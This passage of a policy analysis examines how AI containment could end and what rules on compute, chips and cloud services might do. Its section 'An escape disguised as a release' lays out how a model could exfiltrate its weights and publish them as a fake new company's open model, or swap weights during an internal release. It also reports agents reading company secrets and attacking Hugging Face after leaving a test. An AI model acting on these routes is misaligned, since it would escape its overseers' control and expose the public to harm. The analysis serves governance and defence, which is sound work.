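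Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence that weights need more protection. The company delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Some readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between models, which outsiders can't easily check. Still, Amodei has said publicly that the next models need better security than Anthropic had when it decided on the delay.

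*AI Security Priorities* warns that theft of a model's weights could wipe out years of technological advantage. An estimate of years seems too high for a model already on sale, because rivals trail by months, but it could be right for one a company has not released. The paper proposes hardware that would protect the weights even if an attacker got into the surrounding system.

Defences against theft can also hinder an AI that tries to leave. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act expects developers of the riskiest models to use encryption, access controls, protection against insiders and simulated attacks, and to address self-exfiltration as well as theft. In July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets inside the company through weaknesses that a human spy could also have used, which shows why it is sensible to treat the two dangers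 together.

These defences do less to prevent distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that developers may be able to stop direct attempts fairly easily, but have more trouble with rivals that buy records of conversations with their models from third parties.

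### An escape disguised as a release

A large model that got out would still need expensive hardware, and the owner of a hijacked data centre would soon notice. Goedecke suggests that the model could instead copy its weights out and publish them as the first release from a new company, perhaps with a website to make the company look real. Hosting companies rush to offer every strong open model, so they would provide the hardware and their customers would pay for it.

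Parts of this are plausible. DeepSeek was relatively unknown before its first open release, so a strong model from an obscure company might not arouse suspicion. The hosting industry is also large. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. The original developer would probably recognise its model before long, but by then other people would have the weights.

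Getting the weights out is still the hardest step, as Goedecke admits. In the worked example, a model escapes in 3% of years, so a disguised release could happen in at most 3% of years. But it would make an escape much more serious, because the model would no longer have to find or pay for its own servers. Hosts could shut their copies down once they learned the truth, and most large ones probably would, but others abroad might not.

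The copies wouldn't remember the escape and might not work together. Goedecke argues that they would still tend to think alike and would have time to reflect while doing their users' work. It is hard to say how much harm that alone would cause. Containment would have failed just as completely if every copy only wrote code, because criminals could download the model too.

A simpler version might be possible at a company that publishes some models and keeps others closed. An agent helping to prepare a release could replace the open model's weights with the closed model's, or train some of the closed model's abilities into the open one. Staff could easily catch the replacement if they checked the file before publishing it, but the added training would be harder to spot. There is no sign that any model has tried either method.

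### What could change the odds?

The odds would change most if the strongest open developers stopped publishing. In the example, cutting the chance of publication to 5% a year reduces the total chance of containment ending to 17% and makes theft the largest remaining route. A complete stop looks unlikely soon, partly because a company can keep its best model closed and publish a weaker one. In October 2026, Meta released the closed model Muse Wonder, then published the weights of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open three days later, according to *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026). If other developers copied Meta, the lag between closed and open models might grow, but containment of each ability would still end eventually.

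A lasting lead in computation could also help. In May, Anthropic argued that democracies have a substantial lead and should avoid squandering it. More chips alone haven't given closed companies a very long lead so far, but AI-assisted research might. METR found that by October, Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Wu reports that METR attributed this mainly to Anthropic's use of AI in its research rather than to faster growth in training computation.

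Suppose open models are four months behind when closed models start improving twice as fast, and open models keep improving at the old pace. A year later, they will be eight months behind. But open developers can use AI in their research too. If open models also start improving twice as fast, they will fall no further behind, and they will reach any given ability sooner than at the old pace.

A slowdown that binds only closed companies would instead give defenders less time to prepare. Suppose that without a slowdown, closed models would gain a dangerous new ability on 1 March 2027 and open models would match it 93 days later, on 2 June. If closed companies wait six weeks and open developers don't, closed models gain the ability on 12 April. The public can still download a model with that ability on 2 June, so defenders have 51 days to prepare instead of 93.

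That calculation assumes that open developers make progress without help from the leaders. *America First*, which calls its reasoning speculative, argues that slowing American companies would probably also slow open models elsewhere, which partly depend on American work. If half of the open developers' progress during those six weeks depended on the leaders, the open model would arrive on 23 June, and defenders would have 72 days. *America First* adds that companies could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal work as much. That would preserve their lead, but the strongest models would spend longer inside the companies, where theft and escape are the main dangers.

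In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping development infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want a one-sided pause, and wants coordination with China alongside export controls. Anthropic's six-week delay is one-sided for now, and he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what Anthropic does with the time. If Anthropic halved the chances of both theft and self-exfiltration, the total chance of containment ending in the worked example would fall only from 74% to 72%. For an internal model that no other developer could match within the year, the publication route would be closed, and the same work would cut the total from about 13% to 6%.

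## Why do today's compute rules weaken as open-weight models improve?

The main laws that use computation to identify risky AI models count only the operations used in training. Each year, that count becomes a worse measure of what a model can do, because developers need less training to reach a given ability and users can add more ability afterwards. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't need to train anything, so a training threshold never applies to them.

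### Why computation looked easy to govern

Building a powerful model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy and send abroad in seconds, while chips are physical goods. Sastry and colleagues made the full case for governing chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes their description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable, and produced via an extremely concentrated supply chain".

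A large training run is detectable because of its size. Suppose an H100 GPU manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its advertised maximum. Training a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days would then take about 32,000 H100s, which would cost about $139 million to rent at $2 an hour each. A site that large uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. But as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out, power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and nobody has published an error rate for attempts to do so.

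Computing power is excludable because a government can refuse an export licence, and a chip in one company's data centre can't also be in another's. It is quantifiable because engineers can count operations. A handful of governments can control the supply because very few companies make advanced chips or the machines for making them.

Regulators also like to measure computation because they can know the amount before anyone knows what the model can do. A law can therefore impose duties before release and exempt small developers.

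### The thresholds in force

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI oversight, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). These laws require developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with the compute threshold set at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act is stricter, with a threshold of 10^25. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely follows the state laws' definitions.

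| Rule | Training operations | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 | Passed, with California's in force since January |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Bill before Congress |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace large parts of the state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could no longer set their own rules requiring developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents.

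These thresholds already miss some very capable models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 is above the European threshold but below the American one, and that Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well, is below both.

Later models are larger, but not always by enough to cross these lines. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3, would cross the European line after about 16 trillion tokens. It would cross the American line only after about 160 trillion, far more than open developers have usually reported using. Reinforcement learning adds more operations, so this estimate doesn't establish whether Kimi K3 crossed the American line.

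Regulators also have to rely on developers to report how much compute they used. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check that figure, or to check whether a developer had disclosed every training run.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, an ability that takes C operations today will take

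C / 3^t

after t years. The amount has fallen tenfold when 3^t = 10, which gives t = ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 10^25, well below the American line, and it would soon drop below the European one too.

The threefold rate is rounded but close to an estimate by Ho and colleagues, which Kembery cites. They estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months.

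| Time to halve | Fall per year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 months | 4.8-fold | 1.5 years |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 8.4 months | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years |
| 13 months | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |

Kembery also describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which leading models help researchers find better algorithms. The largest companies' growth would then make it cheaper for everyone else to develop models with dangerous abilities.

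Regulators face pressure to raise the compute threshold, although the obvious remedy is to lower it every year. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU AI Act's threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations. The Act allows updates but contains no formula for them. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

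A single compute threshold can't cover only the leading models and also keep covering a particular dangerous ability, because the first purpose requires raising it over time and the second requires lowering it. If separate thresholds for the two purposes both started at 10^26, then after two years at the rates above, the first would be at 1.6 × 10^27 and the second at 1.1 × 10^25, a 144-fold difference.

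Lowering the compute threshold far enough to cover small models would also affect many harmless projects. Puri measured the compute behind some ordinary uses of AI, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls and recommending products. Each used more compute than any of the fraud and propaganda campaigns in the same study, so a limit low enough to stop those campaigns would also have stopped these ordinary uses.

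### Reusing other people's training

A developer that starts from somebody else's model benefits from that model's training without having to repeat it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists ways that Pistillo and Villalobos found to build a leading model under a compute threshold. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, reuse parts of several, or expand a small trained model into a larger one.

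Fine-tuning is particularly hard to catch with a compute threshold. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on another 10 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^18 operations by the same rule of thumb, roughly a six-millionth of the European limit. That little training can still meaningfully change what a model can do, since the s1 researchers taught a model to reason at length with only 1,000 examples.

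A law can deal with part of this by counting the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the FRONTIER Act's definition does. Distillation is harder to count, because the student is a separate model and its developer may never have had the teacher's weights. The bill's definition doesn't add the teacher's computation to the student's. If a company uses 10^27 operations to train a model and a rival uses 10^25 to train another on its answers, only the first company exceeds the American threshold, although the rival's model may be nearly as good at some tasks.

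### Extra inference and better tools

Users can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer, having it try a problem many times, or connecting it to software that helps with the work. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains" and argue that rules centred on the model become less effective as the gains grow.

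Repeated attempts are the simplest example. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent tries (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). This helps when the user can tell which try worked. An attacker knows at once whether a program has broken into a server, but someone with 50 designs for a pathogen can't find the right one without a laboratory. Extra inference therefore probably weakens training thresholds more for hacking than for biology.

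Goemans and colleagues cite a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers had it generate many answers and combine them repeatedly. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Both comparisons rely on benchmarks, which tend to overstate small models' abilities, and extra inference can only partly replace training.

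Tools can matter as much as extra time. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and debugger, was the first AI agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to Goemans and colleagues. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own complex attack system around Claude Code. Once someone publishes the design of such a system, anyone can use it with any suitable model.

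Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which has a commercial reason to want regulators to look beyond companies that train models. But Ansari, who works at a university, reaches a similar conclusion. The European, British and revoked American thresholds all omit inference. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that uses much more computation on each answer. The reduction would vary greatly between tasks.

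A user who replaces training with inference still needs chips, but pays a little for each task instead of a large sum upfront. No threshold in force counts the compute used for inference.

### Skipping the training run

Better algorithms might cut the cost of training a model with a given ability from $139 million to $46 million in a year. But from the day a developer publishes a model's weights, users pay only for inference, which for Kimi K3 cost $64 an hour on rented machines.

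Training thresholds can still apply to the developer before it releases a model's weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights is one of the changes that can require a developer to reassess a model's catastrophic risk and publish the results. This could expose a danger in time for an American company to change its plans. But the bill places no equivalent duty on the thousands of people who later download the model. Such a duty would be hard to write because most of them never train anything and many live in other countries.

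Open weights also make it much easier to get around a compute threshold in other ways. Even a small group can fine-tune a published model freely and use it to build attack tools without a provider noticing.

Ansari describes Hooker's argument that training thresholds are short-sighted because the relationship between training computation and risk keeps changing. Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds as a practical first filter, provided that regulators also test what models can do and monitor them after release. Their position is more convincing because a threshold is still an easy way to find the few companies whose next model might have new capabilities, even though it can't reliably identify everyone with access to existing ones.

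### Who gains most from efficiency?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes the best argument that compute still matters. Better algorithms let more people afford to reach a given capability (the access effect) and let everyone get a better model from the same hardware (the performance effect). The companies with the most hardware benefit too, so they should still be the first to reach new capabilities.

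Suppose a large company can use 10^27 operations for a training run and a small one can use 10^25. Suppose also that neither buys more chips, and that the computation needed for any given ability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Operations the ability needs today | Large company reaches it | Small company reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Now | In 4.2 years |
| 10^28 | In 2.1 years | In 6.3 years |
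| 10^29 | In 4.2 years | In 8.4 years |

The large company stays 4.2 years ahead however fast the algorithms have already improved, and its lead grows if it keeps buying chips. But the small company eventually reaches every ability in the table, so having more hardware doesn't let the large company exclude anyone permanently.

The real lead is much shorter than this calculation suggests. On the same assumptions, a company with ten times as much computation should be 2.1 years ahead. Anthropic outspent Minimax and Z.ai at least tenfold in 2025, yet open models trail closed ones by only about three to ten months. At a threefold yearly improvement, a company would need only 1.3 to 2.5 times as much computation to get a lead of that length. Anthropic also has many more customers to serve, which explains part of the difference, and copying the leaders probably explains much of the rest.

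People who could never afford to train a model themselves wait only until somebody publishes one.

The performance effect gives regulators a reason to watch the largest developers closely, because new dangers should appear in their models first. It also gives defenders some months with better models than attackers have. But it doesn't keep an ability away from anyone for long, and Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that governments should prepare for dangerous abilities to become widely available.

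### Shutdown laws need someone to obey them

Two bills proposed in Congress after the attack on Hugging Face would let the American government stop a dangerous model by giving orders to a company. These orders would work best while that company controls every copy of the model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would do more than require companies to have a working way to shut their models down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use it, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. As drafted, the bill covers a company only if it meets all of these conditions:

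- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computation at market prices.
- It offers that system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

Anthropic and OpenAI would presumably qualify under the bill. Somebody running a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 on a private server would not, because they sell no access and earn far less than $500 million. The bill applies to operators as well as developers, so a large hosting company could qualify if it earned enough from an open model. It could be told to stop running its own copies, but its customers could move to another host.

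The bill's dollar threshold would also weaken faster than a threshold based on a count of operations, because training gets cheaper as chip prices fall and algorithms improve, while only better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to any given level falls about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model just over the $100 million threshold could be matched for about $25 million a year later. The bill requires officials to update its definitions annually and to consider how developers make their weights available, so they could extend it to some open models, but they would still need to find someone able to carry out the order.

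Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, told CNBC in August that Congress should pass it that year because "the advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Yet the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, but after they had left the test environment, so lawyers could argue about whether the attack would count as an incident.

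The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a risk that one incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new evidence. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

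These orders could cover fine-tuned and compressed versions of the model, and even later models trained largely on its outputs. But they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act together with them. An order would therefore not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights and runs them alone. The bill also doesn't mention recalling weights that a developer has already published.

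An order could do much more before publication, because the bill counts making a model available for copying as deployment. The Secretary could therefore stop an American company from releasing dangerous weights, at least for a few months at a time. The bill's definition of a developer is broad enough to include foreign companies that do business with Americans, but an order would be hard to enforce against one with no American staff or assets. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would fall outside the bill.

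Neither bill was close to becoming law in mid-September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one member, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add containment rules to the act in response to the Hugging Face attack. Such rules could make closed developers' test environments safer, but they wouldn't let anyone switch off a model running on someone else's machine.

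## What would rules on chips, data centres and cloud services have to do?

Rules on computing power can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. They could still give governments a say over the next generation of models before the weights exist, and limit how many copies of a dangerous model run uncontrolled. They could also help authorities find and stop the largest deployments, and ensure that defenders keep more computing power than attackers. All of this depends on monitoring large collections of chips; extending that to small ones would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers.

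| Instrument | What it could preserve | Readiness in late 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release conditions on large training runs | A say before weights exist | Needs new law but little new technology | Officials decide who may build and publish |
| Chip registries and location checks | Ability to find large sites | Basic tools exist, legislation is pending | Governments and chip makers learn who owns what |
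| Export controls | Limit on scale, defenders' lead | In force | Ordinary foreign buyers lose access too |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Ability to find and stop large deployments | Records exist, but companies don't pool them | Companies investigate their customers |
| Chips that meter or limit their own use | Limit on scale | Years away | Somebody holds a switch over other people's chips |
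| Reserved computing time | More computation for defenders | Could start now | Public money, and officials choose who counts as a defender |
| Treaty verification | A say before weights exist, across borders | Depends on immature tools | Foreign inspectors enter data centres |

### Conditions on large training runs

A government could require developers to register large training runs in advance and accept conditions on what happens afterwards. The developer would report how many chips it planned to use and where, let outside evaluators test the model, and wait for their results before publishing the weights. Other conditions could cover security against theft or early access for defenders. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws require such advance permission.

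Registration works best if it depends on the number of chips as well as the number of operations. Kimi K2.5 probably stayed below the European threshold for operations, but training it in 90 days would take about 1,900 H100s working together. Requiring anyone who assembles 1,000 H100s to register would cover such a run, at least in countries with that rule.

The drawback is that whoever grants permission also decides who may compete. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would make abuse harder, and the secrecy around the American framework for AI models shows why these safeguards matter. Officials would still have to judge risks that nobody can measure well, and large companies can survive delays that would put a start-up out of business.

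### Knowing where the chips are

A registry records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want sellers to apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm between visits that they were still there. Officials would also check that chips declared broken or obsolete really went out of use. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

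Location checks could replace some of the visits. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than a millisecond, the chip must be less than about 100 km away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer while the key stays secret.

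Georgetown University's research centre CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell which country a chip is in for most countries, but not to distinguish Singapore from the nearest part of Malaysia. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't identify its user, who may be renting it from another continent.

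Nvidia has started to do some of this itself. On 30 November, the company said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free tracking software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses data from servers and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be, and that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will begin.

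The industry has been less confident in public. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a claim by Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions they could of course track chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia's November announcement makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for basic tracking.

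The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows periodic audits, or certification by an American company that it still controls its chips, instead of signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that smugglers could prepare for predictable audits, and that a later version of the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about audits is sound. Commerce could address it by making the audits random.

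Locating a chip also doesn't stop it from working. Hendrycks and colleagues want chips that can disable themselves after crossing an unauthorised border. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that a clause prevents the bill from being read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". If Congress passes the bill in that form, the government may learn that a chip has gone missing and still have no way to turn it off.

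### Export controls

Export controls limit how fast developers in the targeted countries can train new models and how many copies of existing ones they can run. For years the controls had an obvious gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent one in Malaysia.

The United States closed part of that gap on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send chips to overseas data centres that supply significant amounts of computation to companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres must find out who owns or controls their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. It also requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where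 the Bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that buyers with American parent companies can avoid the requirement for these five countries if the exporter files reports.

The limit is 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. A chip's points are its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it roughly 16,000 points, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

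Congress is close to going further. In July, Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported a plan to attach three chip bills to the Senate's annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this is a good way to get a contested measure through. The last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The three bills would do the following:

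- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, with 150 days to bring their rules into line.

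A senior House Republican released the full text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it includes versions of all three measures and a licence requirement for remote access to AI chips. The bill was not yet law, but they report that the House could vote on it that week.

Critics doubt that export controls achieve much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released a very good model by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. This is strong evidence that controls won't prevent capable open models. It is weaker evidence that they won't limit the scale at which models are used, because a company can train an excellent model and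 still lack the chips to run a million copies.

Limiting chips also conflicts with discouraging open releases. A chip shortage is already one reason Chinese companies publish their weights, so tighter controls might slow the next Chinese model but also make its developer more likely to release its weights. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but it is a drawback for anyone who supports the controls mainly for containment.

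### Checking who rents the machines

Large uncontrolled deployments are easiest to find through cloud companies, since they already record each customer's usage for billing. They can also stop such a deployment by turning off the machines, even if the developer published the weights years ago.

Know-your-customer rules, borrowed from banking, would make cloud providers verify who is renting large amounts of computation and why. Ansari describes a scheme by Egan and Heim in which a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a set limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Running one copy of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s for a month uses about 23,000 chip-hours, while running 1,000 H100s for a month uses 720,000.

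The rules proposed so far mostly concern training, where a few identifiable customers book many chips for months. To cover inference as well, they would have to distinguish customers who rent bare machines to run a private model from those who buy answers through an API. Machine rental looks much like training, so the rules could use the same chip-hour count for both. API customers may send thousands of small automated requests a minute, which makes identity checks harder and monitoring much more intrusive. A sensible extension would therefore start with machine rental and exclude individual API requests.

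Providers can also guess what a rented cluster is doing from its power use, network traffic and memory activity. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training this way with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. In a made-up example, suppose 100 of 10,000 large jobs are unreported training runs and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 of the unreported runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false.

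The hardest part is that customers can divide their work between providers. Detecting this would require companies to share records with one another or with the government, and those records would reveal a lot about what their customers are building. Nvidia already has some of this information because it requires neoclouds to list their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips.

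In a later study of controls on inference, Ansari found that 15 of 20 mechanisms rely on technology already in commercial use. The mechanisms work against an ordinary user when the company running the model cooperates, but none is adequate against a company backed by a powerful state. They also cover mainly the big commercial providers, and someone who owns eight suitable GPUs can run a model without a cloud company.

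### Chips that report or limit their own use

A chip could count the operations it performs and stop at a licensed limit. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and network traffic, but these counters are meant for debugging, and a dishonest owner could tamper with them. Adapting them would be the cheapest approach, but Ansari judges it the most vulnerable to cheating.

Ansari describes two designs that should be harder to defeat. Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks a licence and reduces a usage allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. In the other design, a separate processor in a tamper-proof case monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. How much this would slow the chip down is still unknown.

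Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that enough chips would have them four years after that. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would by then take at most a 400th as many. The meters would therefore have to count much smaller jobs than anyone now proposes to regulate.

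Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a cruder limit, in which a chip connects only to chips on an approved list. This would restrict the size of an unlicensed cluster without requiring anyone to count operations, but it wouldn't affect a model that fits on a single chip.

Counting operations can't show what a computation is for. A thousand AI agents looking for software flaws use about the same amount of computation whether the aim is to fix the flaws or exploit them.

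The objection to all these designs is that they would let somebody switch off other people's computers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips, but it also has a point. A criminal or an AI agent that gained this power could shut down every hospital and bank that relied on the same chips. Whoever held the licensing keys would therefore need better security than OpenAI had in July.

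### Computation for defenders

Governments can give defenders more computing power without taking chips away from attackers. A government could easily afford to have 10,000 agents running Kimi K3 search for flaws in widely used software for a month, which would cost about $9 million at the rental price used earlier. It could also contract with cloud companies for capacity that hospitals, utilities and software maintainers could use in an emergency.

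This intrudes less on privacy than anything else in the table and doesn't require any foreign country's consent, but it does the least to contain AI.

### A reporting line at 1,000 accelerators

Suppose a law required anyone who has at least 1,000 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, such as the H100, to report them. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so each copy needs 18 chips and a site with 1,000 chips could hold 55 copies. A model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so each copy fits on one chip and the same site could hold 1,000 copies. At 4 bits, it could hold 5,000.

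In practice, a copy of Kimi K3 needs more memory than that. At 32 chips per copy, as in Hyperstack's demonstration, 1,000 chips would run 31 copies. Each copy can serve many agents, so even a site just below the line could run a large number of them. The table assumes 32 H100s and, as before, an optimistic 50 agents per copy.

| Activity | H100s needed | Caught by a line at 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
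| One private copy of Kimi K3 | 32 | No |
| 1,000 agents running Kimi K3 | 640 | No |
| Training a model like Kimi K2.5 in 90 days | 1,900 | Yes |
| 10,000 agents running Kimi K3 | 6,400 | Yes |
| Training with 10^26 operations in 90 days | 32,000 | Yes |

The threshold would cover the very large projects that matter most for AI research done by AI agents, and most attempts to build a leading model. It would miss a ransomware gang with a few rented servers, a fraud campaign run on ten old GPUs, and anyone who needs only a few answers about a pathogen. It would also miss a developer willing to train slowly on fewer chips. A site with 900 H100s could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in about six months, which is a reason to count chip-hours as well as chips.

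The number of chips also becomes a worse measure of computing capacity as chips improve. A thousand of the newest GPUs, in groups of eight, would run 125 copies of Kimi K3, compared with 31 on older GPUs. Measuring processing performance accounts for faster chips, but memory often matters more for inference, so a good rule would probably measure both.

A reporting threshold of a thousand H100s would affect few small organisations, since that many chips would cost about $30 million. The revoked American order of 2023 set its threshold for clusters much higher, at 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. To cover the hardware needed to run a single copy of Kimi K3, the threshold would have to drop to eight of the newest GPUs, and many universities, hospitals and start-ups would then have to report. To cover the hardware needed to run a 27-billion-parameter model, the government would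 have to register gaming cards. As the threshold fell, the intrusion would grow much faster than the benefit, because a person with one gaming card could easily avoid registering it.

### Chips already sold

Chipmakers can't add a new meter to a chip that has already left the factory, but they can require its owner to install tracking software to keep getting support or new chips. This gives Nvidia some influence over neoclouds, which always want more chips, but very little over someone who bought smuggled ones.

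Rules that cover only new chips could cover most of the world's AI computing power fairly quickly, because chip production is growing. If the computing power of newly sold AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year and nobody scrapped any chips, those that existed when a rule began would provide 40% of all AI computing power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

The old chips would still work, though, and people could do more damage with them each year as models improved. Their shrinking share would therefore offer little protection against hacking or fraud.

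### Training spread over the internet

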